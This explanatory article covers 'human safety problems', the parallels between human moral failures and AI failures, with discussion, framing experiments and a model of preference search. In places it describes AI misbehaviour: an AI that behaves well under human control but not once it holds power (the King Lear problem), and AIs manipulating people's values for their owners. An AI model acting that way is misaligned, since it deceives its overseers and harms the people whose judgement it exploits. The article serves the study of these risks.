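# Human safety problems and their parallels in AI safety

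## What human safety problems are

A human safety problem is a way in which people behave badly, by standards they would endorse on reflection, that has a counterpart in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. For example, people's moral judgement can fail in unfamiliar situations, and their restraint can give way when they have power. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, named the area in two short posts on the forum LessWrong in December 2018. Many safety researchers at the time were studying how to make an AI do what people want, and Dai asked what would happen if they succeeded but the people were unsafe.

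He argued that AI designers have an obligation to ask whether their design makes human weaknesses worse than another design would. They should not start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to show that increasingly powerful AIs stay safe when humans train them and work beside them. Designers also have an opportunity to use AI to reduce human weaknesses. AI might help people reflect on moral and philosophical questions or, much more drastically, transfer power from humans who are probably unsafe to AIs designed for safety from the start.

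Dai illustrated the obligation with a toy case for a puzzled commenter. In it, nobody has invented nuclear weapons, and someone builds an AI that does exactly what its user wants. The AI is very good at weapons technology and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that the weapons never exist. But once more than one nation has the AI, the weapons come early and every other kind of progress lags behind, even though the AI never disobeys anyone. Dai was comparing this world with one that has no AI, and he granted that an obedient AI may still be a great improvement on a disobedient one.

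### The terms

Dai took his vocabulary from machine learning, in which a system learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The training distribution is the range of situations those examples come from. For a learner driver, it might be dry roads in one small town. A distributional shift is a difference between that range and the situations the learner now faces, such as the driver's first icy motorway. For machines, the Issawiki page *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its work in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office.

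An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen, or found by search, because it makes a system judge wrongly. For example, a spammer might try hundreds of wordings until one gets past the filter. Because the spammer is searching for a mistake, a filter that does very well on ordinary mail can still fail on the message the spammer picks.

The value function of a person or a machine is whatever in it ranks outcomes as better or worse. When someone turns down a better-paid job to stay near ageing parents, something in that person has ranked the two lives, and "value function" is a name for the something. For people the term is an idealisation, since nobody has found a tidy ranking stored in anyone's head. (Some machine-learning researchers use the same words for a narrower quantity, the reward that a system expects from a given point onwards.)

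An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or operator wants. A travel agent who books the holiday a client asked for is intent-aligned in the same sense, even if the holiday is a terrible idea. An AI is corrigible if it willingly lets the people in charge correct it, modify it or shut it down. Similarly, a corrigible builder stops work when the householders tell him to, without obstructing them.

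Intent alignment and corrigibility both leave it to a person to decide what ought to happen. This is attractive because nobody knows how to write the answer down for a machine, but it also means that the AI will act on the person's mistakes. Dai even wrote that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety.

The first of Dai's two problems is that AIs may corrupt human values without anyone intending it. They could give people so much power so quickly that moral development cannot keep up, or offer new pleasures that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do in a weaker form. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what its users most want may in effect be searching for adversarial examples on their value functions. It may also produce, at their request, a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai acknowledged that new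 technologies and addictions would arrive without AI, but he expected AI to speed up their arrival more than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle them.

AIs may also corrupt people's values deliberately, on someone's orders. When many AIs have different owners, each owner has an incentive to shift other people's values for the owner's benefit, even if the others lose more than the owner gains. Dai expected manipulating values to be easier than protecting them. As a partial solution, he sketched an AI that ultimately answers to idealised humans, who reason in a safe environment and so avoid some of these pressures.

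### Which failures have human counterparts

Nobody seems to have drawn up a careful list of the pairs. Issawiki has a three-row table, which its author calls speculative and "probably a dumb idea". It pairs distributional shift with evolutionary mismatch, the poor fit between inherited instincts and modern life. It pairs reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure without doing the task, with drug addiction and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. The remaining row pairs misaligned AI with the principal-agent problem, the economists' term for employees or officials whose interests differ from those of the people they act for. That pair fits the idea poorly because the problem arises between two parties, neither of which needs to have a defect.

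Dai and others supplied further pairs in discussion. With those included, the parallels look like this:

| Failure | In an AI | In people | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | A speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings handles noisy ones poorly | Instincts that suited small bands of foragers misfire in a modern city | Close: a learned or inherited response runs on past the conditions that shaped it |
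| Adversarial examples | A picture with a tiny, deliberate alteration gets the wrong label | A false argument convinces nearly everyone who hears it | Loose for values: the picture has a correct label to check against, and a value judgement may not |
| Reward hacking | A system finds a way to collect points without doing its task | A drug gives the feeling of reward without any of the things that feeling evolved to track | Close in mechanism, though no designer set the human's task |
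| Unsafe exploration | A learning robot tries an action to see what happens and causes damage that nobody can repair | A society builds a technology that destroys it through carelessness or bad luck | Loose: the gamble is similar, but many people take it together, so coordination can fail as well as judgement |
| Loss of restraint under power | An AI that behaves well while humans are in control stops doing so once it is in control | A ruler who was considerate among equals turns cruel when nobody can object | Close as a problem of prediction, loose as to cause |

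In the case of power, writers have mostly used a human problem to describe an AI one. Good behaviour from someone without power is poor evidence of how the same person would behave with it, and Holden Karnofsky, in *AI safety seems hard to measure*, expects people testing AI to run into the same difficulty. He calls it the King Lear problem, after the king who gives his realm to the daughters who flattered him while he still ruled. According to a forum comment preserved on Issawiki, human friendliness is largely a tool for getting along with others of similar strength and often breaks down when one side gains a lot of power, so an AI that faithfully imitated ordinary human friendliness would also copy the breakdown. If that is right, the human weakness is one possible source of the AI's.

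### Rare bugs or a small safe region

Paul Christiano, who was then developing one of the main approaches to intent alignment, asked Dai what the analogy added, since hardly anyone disputes that some inputs make people behave badly by their own considered standards. Christiano also thought that the details of the human problem and the available solutions were quite different from those for security holes in machine-learning systems, so he had not emphasized the parallel himself.

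Dai answered that the analogy had changed how much he trusted people. He had previously thought that humans behave badly in rare edge cases, much as software with bugs does. He now thought that they "probably only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" of the possible inputs, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour.

A designer who accepts only the weak claim, that people have rare bugs, can keep human judgement as the default and patch it with second opinions, cooling-off periods, better training for supervisors and a list of known traps. On this view, an AI that asked its user before doing anything unusual would be reasonably safe.

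If the strong claim is right, asking the user is no longer a safe fallback, because the question is also an input. If it describes a situation far from anything the user has experienced, their "yes" is unreliable, and the description might even harm them. Dai drew this consequence in another exchange. The AI would have to break its question into smaller ones that the person can safely handle, and infer from the answers what the person would say about the whole. The AI also cannot simply keep people within the range of situations they can safely handle, because nobody can say where that range ends. An AI that changes the world quickly moves everyone towards the limit of that range, even if it asks permission at each step.

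Dai based the strong claim on how humans originated. He argued that humans are a kind of machine intelligence, at least partly made up of modules that learn much as machine-learning systems do, and that evolution put them together with little foresight, so they should be expected to have the same safety problems. He compared the human to a badly designed AI, full of security holes and confused about its own goals, which is safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. This argument gives a reason to expect safety problems in humans, but it doesn't establish how extensive they are.

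A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought the analogy was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do not know, so they should often notice when an input is strange. Dai replied that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, which are persuasive but wrong arguments. The researcher agreed on balance, but pointed out that human reasoning has coped well in environments very different from the one it evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on images very similar to their training data.

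Dai accepted that quick intuition and slow reasoning check each other, and that this often stops people from exploiting one another. This check fails when both err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or when one is so confident that it overrides the other. He suggested Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases where ordinary humans had got past the check. He doubted it would hold under heavier optimisation pressure, meaning a harder search for whatever works.

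The human record of coping with new surroundings is evidence against the strong claim for distributional shift. It is much weaker evidence about adversarial examples, because until recently only other people were searching for them. The weak claim is largely uncontroversial, but the strong claim remains a hypothesis and may hold for only some kinds of input.

### No human is safe with absolute power

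The best-known statement of the idea came a month after Dai's posts, in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo sorted people's reasons for thinking AI safety important into six arguments, which he did not necessarily endorse. The fourth, which he said Dai had recently highlighted, is that nobody can be trusted with absolute power, because humanity's long-term future would not reliably turn out well whoever held it. An AI that works out and carries out the values of even a very altruistic person would therefore not be enough to ensure a good future.

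A prosaic version of this argument rests on the corrupting effect of power and on how closely morality is tied to social signalling. Ngo thought a subtler version was stronger. Treating people as mostly rational agents with goals and values makes sense in everyday life but breaks down in extreme cases, such as addictive stimuli and bizarre moral predicaments, which suggests that human values are somewhat incoherent. Running one person's brain for a billion years would be another extreme case, and by the end its values would very likely have changed in ways the original person would reject. Yet a good future requires a human, or a succession of humans, to keep broadly acceptable values over astronomically long periods. Ngo doubted that committees or democracies would do much better. He asked only for "broadly acceptable" values because he was unsure how much change people should be willing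 to accept, but he was prepared to rule out some outcomes, such as wanting one's enemies to suffer as much as possible.

Dai's two problems are more pressing than the drift in values that Ngo describes. They require only an AI that gives people new powers or temptations faster than they learn to manage them, or a rival with an AI and a motive to use it. Ngo suggested that dealing with the drift might wait until civilisation is stable, and that advanced AI might help to slow it.

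Ngo's fifth argument concerned misuse and vulnerabilities: destructive weapons, AI-assisted totalitarianism, hacked infrastructure, and technologies that wipe people out by accident. Dai asked how this differed from the fourth argument. If an AI accidentally destroyed everyone while pursuing a good goal, researchers would count that as a failure of AI safety and study it as a problem of safe exploration. Dai asked why the human version shouldn't likewise be called a human safety problem.

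The commenter ESRogs suggested that the fifth argument is about people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, while the fourth raises the possibility that anyone would turn out that way, given enough power and a weird enough situation. Ngo agreed and proposed imagining a world controlled by a few wise and benevolent people, with an AI that obeys their practical commands but cannot help them with ethics. Misuse would no longer be a worry in that world, but the fourth argument would still apply.

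Dai accepted the distinction but objected to the labels. He said that "AI safety problems" covers both short-term and long-term problems, so "human safety problems" should too. His own posts had focused on the long term because the short-term dangers were already widely recognised. Dai's usage is more convenient, since the same weakness can matter on both timescales. For example, the impatience that leads people to release a dangerous technology next year could also ruin a civilisation over a thousand years. Ngo, however, has since added a note to his post saying that he no longer really thinks of the fourth argument as an AI safety problem.

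### How researchers received the idea

In a comment on his second 2018 post, Dai asked why he seemed to be the first person to publicise such an obvious parallel. His earlier, quieter attempts to raise it with people who worked on machine-learning safety had mostly gone unanswered. He wondered whether they were too absorbed in narrow technical problems, worried about public relations, or too optimistic to look for evidence that the problem was harder than they thought.

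One commenter replied that the problem was under-discussed but far from new, and that people had been discussing it under other names. Many who feared misuse of AI more than accidents did so because they expected power to corrupt. Some of the same ground was covered in discussions of superstimuli and of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The commenter granted that hardly anyone had framed these as machine-learning safety problems that occur in humans, and thought it would be productive to go through the known AI failures and see how each applies to people. Dai agreed, but felt that this missed his main point, that the framing makes it plain how far alignment to human users falls short of safety.

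The Berkeley researcher had more mundane explanations. People are busy, and writing in public takes time. Readers who agree with a post usually say nothing, so silence is a weak sign of agreement. Papers on this topic also felt harder to publish. Those who hope to improve safety step by step as AI grows more capable can leave the problem to the future, though Dai thought even they should acknowledge that it exists.

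DeepMind's safety team had recently proposed a plan for aligning a single AI with a single user, and Dai had asked how it dealt with users who are not safe. A member of the team called this "an obviously important problem" but said it lay outside the plan, which concentrated on what the team saw as the hardest technical part. Dai objected that a user's values might give sensible answers over a narrow range and nonsense elsewhere. If the AI pursued the nonsense, a definition of alignment that ignores the user's defects would still count it as aligned. He accepted that assuming a safe user could be good practice for the full problem, provided researchers were clear that they were making this assumption.

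In all of these exchanges, people disagreed about who should work on such weaknesses, but rarely about whether humans have them. One researcher who debated the question with Dai at length saw most of them as part of making the future go well, rather than part of getting AIs to do what people want, and expected the remedies to be mainly changes on the human side. Dai thought human coordination was so difficult that somebody had to look for technical remedies as well.

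### Later work under the name

Parts of the idea spread separately. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contrasts persuading someone, which is easy to measure, with helping them work out what is true, which is not, and credits Dai with the example. Dai's *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* started a list that others could extend. An entry added in October 2020 covers persuasion tools that wreck a society's ability to reason together.

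In *Morality is Scary* (December 2021), Dai argued that human morality often comes out of status games that amplify random parts of what people value, with frightening results. In an April 2022 post, he asked whether there is a broad basin of attraction around human values, that is, whether an agent that starts out with roughly the right values would tend to correct itself.

No field has formed around the label. LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Human-AI Safety*, had twenty-four entries by March 2025. Dai's four posts are at the top of the list, but several of the others have little to do with his question, such as a survey of methods for making language models forget training data and a call for fellowship applications. The AI Alignment Forum's page of the same name listed only seven posts in late 2025 and was still marked as a stub.

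In November 2025 Dai published a list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, with a section on human-AI safety. He defines this as the risks of extinction-scale catastrophe or vast suffering that arise from the interaction between human nature and AI design. The section includes conflicts of value between people, the desire for status (which one person can satisfy only at another's expense), and distributional shift. He includes the effect of AI-granted power under distributional shift, for instance power over space colonies or huge virtual worlds, and leaves open whether such power corrupts people or reveals what they were already like.

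He explains why he made the catalogue in a companion post, *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. If decision-makers cannot see a problem, the AI that companies deploy is unlikely to include a solution to it, so he considers it more valuable to make the problem understandable than to work on it directly. He adds that some of the problems he has raised have become easier for others to see over the years.

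The academic philosophers Dale and Saad raise a related worry in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They argue from humanity's moral track record that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, and they find it far from obvious what to align it with instead. The track record provides some evidence for the idea of human safety problems, which has mostly lacked it. Dai himself has asked for research into how serious these problems are.

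## Human judgement in unfamiliar situations

People learn right and wrong from a fairly narrow range of cases, such as family quarrels, broken promises, thefts and deaths. Dai's argument about distributional shift is that people's moral instincts still produce judgements about cases outside this range, where there is little reason to trust them.

Dai extended the argument in a reply to a commenter who doubted that anyone's values would turn random. The commenter expected to feel indifferent if asked to rank two completely alien situations. Dai concluded that people's values apply to high-level mental models of physical reality, not to physical reality directly. A woman's love for her brother, for example, attaches to her model of him as a person with a history and a future, not to the particular atoms in his body. If she meets something so strange that she cannot form a model of it, she has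 nothing to evaluate.

A person who can't form a mental model of an unfamiliar situation has no verdict on it. If an old model partly fits, they reach a verdict, but it depends on which old model happened to come to mind. An arbitrary verdict is more dangerous than none, because it can feel just like ordinary moral conviction. Someone with no verdict at least has some warning, although if they are indifferent between two futures, they may accept whichever is offered.

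Models can also go wrong in everyday situations. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities work by fooling the part of the mind that estimates how much good a gift will do. The donor's concern for other people is sound, but their estimate is wrong.

The commenter thought that many choices are hard because people lack facts. Someone who cannot choose between spending on schools and hospitals usually cannot predict what either would achieve, and a good argument would change their beliefs but not their values. That is probably right about schools and hospitals. Dai's main example is harder to explain this way, because a person could know exactly how a computer program works and still not know what to do with it.

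### The creatures in the game

Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved a species of artificial creatures that seem sentient. Dai asked whether you may shut the game down, then asked six more questions. Some involve the game's random seed, the number from which a program generates its apparently random events. Running the game again from the same seed produces the same history and the same creatures.

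The questions are hard because people have learned little about them from ordinary deaths. When a person dies, their experience ends, their memories vanish, nobody can bring them back and no duplicate carries on. These things have always happened together, so nobody has had to learn which of them makes killing wrong, but in the game some can happen without the others.

One commenter tried to answer Dai's list with an idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued that the great crime is to destroy something unique and irreplaceable.

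| Dai's question | What comes apart | Answer if uniqueness is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| May you simply shut the game down? | Nothing, as this is closest to ordinary killing | No |
| May you do it if you save the game first? | Stopping a life and losing it for good | Yes, if there is a chance of resuming it |
| What if you save it but never plan to resume? | Being able to return and actually returning | Yes, on the same condition |
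| What if you cannot save it, but could recreate the creatures from the seed? | An individual and the recipe for one | Unclear |
| What if other copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy, some of them for ever? | The end of one run and the end of the creatures | Yes, if something unique needs the resources |
| May you shut down one of two identical copies on the same computer? | The number of copies and the existence of the creatures | The same |
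| What do you owe the creatures in general, such as relief from suffering or happier lives? | Not killing them and treating them well | None without a further theory |

Dai replied with a stranger case. Two computers are completely isolated from each other, and one creature lives in each. The first creature can press a button that blows up the other computer, and gets a small reward for it. In Aaronson's theory, the reason not to destroy a mind is that doing so deprives everyone else of its knowledge and experience. The first creature never had access to the other's knowledge or experience, so the theory gives it no reason not to press the button. In a second version, the first creature can read the other's mind, and the other is suffering terribly with no end in sight. The theory now implies that the first creature should preserve the sufferer as a store of knowledge.

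The commenter answered that the principle was never meant to cover every imaginable case, and that it makes intuitive sense in many real ones. This is a fair defence of the principle as a rule of thumb, but it also illustrates Dai's point. A rule that works well in familiar cases can lead to terrible decisions in slightly different ones, and nothing in the rule shows where it stops working.

Dai rejected the cautious policy of never shutting the game down. If ending the game is morally permissible, keeping it running could waste a lot of resources that might have created more value elsewhere, and could prolong extreme suffering. He tentatively thought that you may end the game only if the creatures' remaining lives would contain more bad experience than good, and their value to others does not make up for it. He expected a very cautious AI to have similar trouble, because it might be unable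 to decide or might make many poor choices that merely seem safe.

### Whether someone's values can be mistaken

When an image classifier labels a dog as a toaster, anyone can compare the label with the dog. A commenter asked Dai what human values could be compared with in the same way. A person's values are the standard that an aligned AI is supposed to follow, and a standard cannot be wrong when measured against itself. If there is an objective morality by which those values could be wrong, designers should presumably align the AI with that instead.

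The commenter also doubted that "arbitrary" was much of a criticism. If someone values one thing for the sake of another, the second is what they really care about. Every chain of reasons like this ends in something they value for no further reason, so all basic values are arbitrary in this sense. A random-looking verdict on an alien situation would then be no worse than any other.

Dai admitted that he had no formal account, but replied that people regard some values as more arbitrary than others. Values that someone learned as a child about familiar situations seem less arbitrary, as do values with a deep philosophical justification, such as valuing pleasant conscious experience. A new desire caused by a cosmic ray striking someone's brain would seem much more arbitrary. He thought that a random extrapolation of someone's values was closer to the cosmic ray case.

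This reply assumes that values about familiar cases have a respectable origin, which some philosophers dispute. Dale and Saad illustrate the challenge with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learn that you swallowed the pill, your belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection as the pill, because it gave people values that helped them to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. If such an argument succeeds against all moral values, then the familiar ones differ from those produced by the cosmic ray mainly in being older and more widely shared. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. They also describe a narrower kind that would undermine only people's preference for their own species. This would leave a gap in their beliefs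 about how much AIs matter compared with humans, which Dai's player already has.

Dai also replied that people can use philosophical reasoning to criticise an extrapolation. They can ask whether there is a right way to extend the parts of their values that make most sense, and whether there is an objective morality and what it implies. Even someone who thinks that morality depends on human attitudes can accept much of this. According to constructivism, for example, the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual attitudes, so a person's immediate verdict is wrong if it differs from the procedure's result.

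A more modest answer came up in response to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021), which describes an experiment on how wording sways moral philosophers. A reader suggested that moral intuitions are no evidence of moral truth and only reveal people's own commitments. Horvath replied that biases would still be a problem, because they would often prevent people from finding out what their commitments are. He assumed only that people can sometimes be wrong about them. This answers the objection when someone gives contradictory verdicts on the same facts. But when someone's verdict on an unfamiliar situation is steady, considered and appalling, Dai needs one of his stronger replies.

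Another commenter argued that if we can never identify the situations in which our values go wrong, the problem is hopeless, since any solution would have to identify them. But if we can identify them, the commenter continued, our complete values are sound, because they include our disapproval of these errors. People who regret their social media habit would be an example. On this view, an AI with an accurate model of us would also be protected from such errors.

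Recognising a mistake is a matter of degree, which the dilemma overlooks. A gambler may know on Monday that he should stay at home and still place his bets on Saturday. An accurate model of him contains both attitudes, so an AI that serves him still needs a way to decide which to follow. A mistake that people don't notice in their own thinking may also be obvious to an outsider who compares many people's answers. The problem is therefore unsolved but not hopeless. Much depends on whether somebody recognises the mistake before acting on it and, if not, whether they can undo the damage.

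### Intuition and reasoning as checks on each other

Dai had listed moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms that humans already have. The commenter cousin_it disagreed. He thought that reflection can lead anywhere and that low-level instincts are the real safety check. A grand theory of society may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, while people feel instinctively that killing so many is wrong. Dai answered with his game. Instincts offer some guidance about mass murder, but they were not formed by any experience of saved games and random seeds.

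Rohin Shah, the Berkeley researcher who thought the analogy with machines was weaker than it looks, expected people's quick value judgements to be horribly wrong outside present-day conditions. He did not necessarily expect the same of judgements reached by explicit reasoning. Dai agreed that reasoning might eventually converge on correct answers, given enough time and friendly people to discuss them with. But he thought it could often be wrong in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people, those unusually good at reasoning, would ever reach those answers.

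Dai wanted intuition and reasoning to check each other, but the check fails when they share an error or one overrides the other. Even when it works, it only leaves people confused, and Dai noted that it is unclear what the safe course of action is for someone confused about their own values.

He also asked whether anyone had tried this kind of cross-checking in machine learning. Shah had heard in conversations that inputs which fool one neural network tend to fool others with different designs, so combining several networks mostly does not help. Very different methods, such as comparing a new picture with the most similar stored ones, seemed more robust, but he did not know whether anyone had combined them with neural networks. If the same is true of people, checking intuition and reasoning against each other helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Moral reasoning often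 starts from intuitions about particular cases, so it can easily repeat their errors.

The check matters most when someone meets a moral argument that is persuasive but wrong. Suppose someone tells the player that deleting the creatures is only a pause, because the seed is on file. A pause harms nobody, the argument goes, so deleting them twice harms nobody either, and the player may as well create and delete them a million times for fun. Each step sounds reasonable, but the conclusion may be monstrous. Most listeners would recoil if the argument were about human beings, but with the creatures they may feel nothing, or feel something and not know whether to trust it. Instinct is therefore a poor check on bad arguments just when people have little besides argument to go on.

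Long arguments are harder to judge. If an argument has five steps, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33 percent. A listener who finds each step fairly convincing may also find the conclusion fairly convincing, even though the argument probably contains a mistake.

### Experiments on moral judgement

Shah, summarising Dai's proposal, remarked that human values do not extrapolate well, and pointed to the many different answers people give to the trolley problem. In these thought experiments, a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, they can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Disagreement between people might only mean that they have different values. Experimenters test Dai's worry more directly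 when they change something irrelevant, such as the order of the cases, and see whether the verdicts change.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the cases affected all three groups to a similar degree. Among philosophers who saw Push first, 73 percent rated Push and Switch as morally equivalent, compared with 54 percent of those who saw Switch first. The order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the Doctrine of the Double Effect, according to which it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. 46 percent accepted the doctrine after seeing Push first, compared with 62 percent after seeing Switch first. The philosophers' reasoning seemed to follow their intuitions instead of checking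 them.

For their next study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They tried several ways to remove the effects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They also asked people whether they already knew the problems, had expertise in them, or had held a stable opinion beforehand. They added a case called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into the vehicle's path so that nobody has to push.

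A further test varied the wording. A disaster will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read about how many people would "be saved" and others about how many would "die", although the numbers were equivalent. (A nuclear version used 600 people and a one in three chance.)

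| Judgement | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equally bad (all participants) | 24% when Switch came first | 45% when Push came first |
| Drop and Switch are equally bad (all participants) | 46% when Switch came first | 70% when Drop came first |
| Prefer the gamble (philosophers) | 32% with "saved" | 79% with "die" |
| Prefer the gamble (non-philosophers) | 43% with "saved" | 83% with "die" |

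Changing "saved" to "die" multiplied the philosophers' odds of choosing the gamble by 7.9 and the other group's by 6.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because participants were assigned a wording at random, the gap of 47 percentage points between philosophers who read different versions suggests that at least 47 percent of such philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

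None of the remedies reduced the effects. People in the reflection group took about twice as long over the trolley cases and became less likely to rate a pair as equivalent (39 percent against 54 percent). Reflection therefore changed their judgements, but it left them just as sensitive to order. Most of the philosophers knew about framing effects, but they did no better than the rest. Nor did those who claimed expertise in the problems or reported a stable opinion. This counts against the claim that people who can recognise a bias are immune to it.

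The same experiment offers some support for cousin_it's view. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, people rated Switch 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations. The shift was only 0.18 for Push, which most people find more repellent, so a strong gut reaction seems to have kept their judgement steadier. But a steady judgement can still be wrong, and part of the reaction was to physical contact. People rated Push about half a standard deviation worse than Drop, although in both cases the victim dies as a means to saving the five.

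The finding about principles did not replicate in the later study, where the order of the cases made almost no difference to whether philosophers accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect (59 percent against 62 percent). However, their view of another principle, about harming people face to face, did depend on whether they had seen Push or Drop. The evidence that people adjust their principles to fit accidental judgements is therefore mixed, though the evidence that the judgements are unstable is fairly solid.

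Some of this instability may be rational. People may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and interpret "die" in the same way, in which case the wording does carry information. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubted that this explained their results. If it did, the wording should have had the same effect on both disasters, but answers to the second were closer to an even split.

Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople in a large online study. Taken together, the effects influenced both groups, and their size did not differ significantly between the groups. By a strict criterion, only the "saved" and "die" problem had a significant effect on the philosophers. Laypeople also responded to a simpler change in the wording of a scenario where a man can save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman. The question mentioned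 either the saving or the killing. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the result for this scenario would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. Others had reported that philosophers judge their own actions differently from someone else's, but this bias did not appear in either group.

Professionals other than philosophers also have this problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite Reyna and colleagues (2014), who found that intelligence analysts were more prone than college students to the "saved" and "die" effect. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes professional training alone will make human overseers of AI reliable.

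### How far the experiments reach

The trolley problem is only mildly strange, since everyone in it is human, death is permanent and there are no copies of people. If experts give unstable answers to problems they have known for years, it would be surprising if they gave stable answers about the creatures in Dai's game. However, the experiments cannot show how much worse the instability would be, because none of them measured how it changes as cases become less familiar. It may not grow at all for some unfamiliar cases. For example, a future in which billions of people suffer without end is very far from anyone's experience, but hardly anyone would hesitate to call it bad.

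*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared outlandish cases with more ordinary ones. Participants judged the same six dilemmas, in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, in three rounds about a week apart. Rehren expected these judgements to be less stable than people's answers to two standard questionnaires about morality, but they were similarly stable on three measures. This result fits poorly with the idea that judgement is reliable in familiar situations and unreliable in unfamiliar ones. Reasoned changes of mind did not easily explain the judgements that changed, so some of the arbitrariness that Dai expected in alien situations may already be present in ordinary ones.

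Researchers have begun to collect judgements closer to Dai's example, about AIs that might have minds. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) presents a survey in which 1,108 people each rated 13 entities, from a list of AIs and other things, on their capacity to act and to feel, and on whether they can do wrong or be wronged. A survey like this measures opinion at one time, so it cannot show whether the same people would give the same answers a week later.

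*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes experiments that vary how people picture an AI. In the first, participants read about a hypothetical assistant called Corion, rated how much of a mind it had, and said whether they agreed with statements such as that it is wrong to damage robots without their consent. As the title indicates, the way people picture an AI affects how they respond to it. This effect need not be a bias, because whether an AI is sentient is morally relevant, unlike the order in which two trolley cases are presented. But people judging real AIs may have little evidence apart from such descriptions, which will often come from someone with an interest in the answer.

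All of these studies also rely on what people say about written cases, and people may behave differently. Wiegmann pointed to virtual-reality research by Kathryn Francis, in which people were more willing to sacrifice a life than they were in written cases. Even a perfectly stable answer could be wrong, since a whole society can agree on a mistake. A more direct test of Dai's claim would be to ask the same people his questions about the game several times, in different words and weeks apart, alongside equally difficult questions about everyday life. If he is right, their answers about the game should vary much more.

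## How searching for what people prefer finds their mistakes

People sometimes happen upon a situation they judge badly. They will encounter many more of these if something selects for situations that people like. Dai argued that an AI could do this without intending to deceive, just by trying to find out what its user wants most.

Suppose a woman asks an AI to design her ideal house. The AI generates thousands of designs, predicts how highly she would rate each, and shows her the one with the highest predicted rating. Some designs score well because she would be happy living there. Others score well because the drawings show the house in flattering evening light, or because she forgets that her bad knees would make the stairs difficult. Searching for the highest rating therefore favors houses she would overrate as well as houses that would suit her.

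### Picking the best of a thousand

A little arithmetic gives a sense of how much this matters. Let the rating of each option be the sum of two parts:

rating = true value + error

An option's true value is what the person would think of it on careful reflection. Suppose true value and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Both are measured in standard deviations of true value, so about two-thirds of options have a true value between −1 and 1. The AI looks at 1,000 options and picks the one with the best rating.

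The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If values and errors are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1, ratings have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, because the variances add. The expected highest rating is therefore 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each contributes 2.3 to the highest rating.

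If errors are three times as spread out as values, ratings have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or 3.16, and the winner's expected rating is about 10.2. Only a tenth of this, or 1.0, comes from value.

The person in this example has no bias, since her errors average out to zero over the thousand options. The winner is still overrated because options she greatly overrates are more likely to win. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

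| Options searched | Winner's rating and value, equal spreads | Winner's rating and value, errors three times as spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 and 1.1 | 4.9 and 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 and 2.3 | 10.2 and 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 and 3.4 | 15.4 and 1.5 |

A longer search still helps in this model, though not by much when errors are large. In the last column, going from ten options to a million adds about one unit of value but more than ten units of rating, so the woman would be wildly enthusiastic about a house that is only fairly good.

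An AI that knew the spreads could correct for this by dividing every rating by ten. Its expectations would then be accurate, but it would still choose the same house, because the order of the ratings wouldn't change.

The correction matters more when people judge some options better than others. Suppose 500 of the houses are of a familiar kind, and the woman's errors in rating them are as spread out as their values. The other 500 are unlike anything she has seen, and her errors are three times as spread out. The best-rated familiar house has an expected rating of 4.3 and an expected value of 2.1. The best-rated strange house has an expected rating of 9.6 but an expected value of only 1.0, and it will almost always have the highest rating overall. Searching for high ratings therefore tends to lead people away from the situations they judge well, even if nobody intends this. Correcting the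 ratings separately for each kind of house would reverse the choice, but the AI would need to know which of her judgements are unreliable.

### When a longer search does harm

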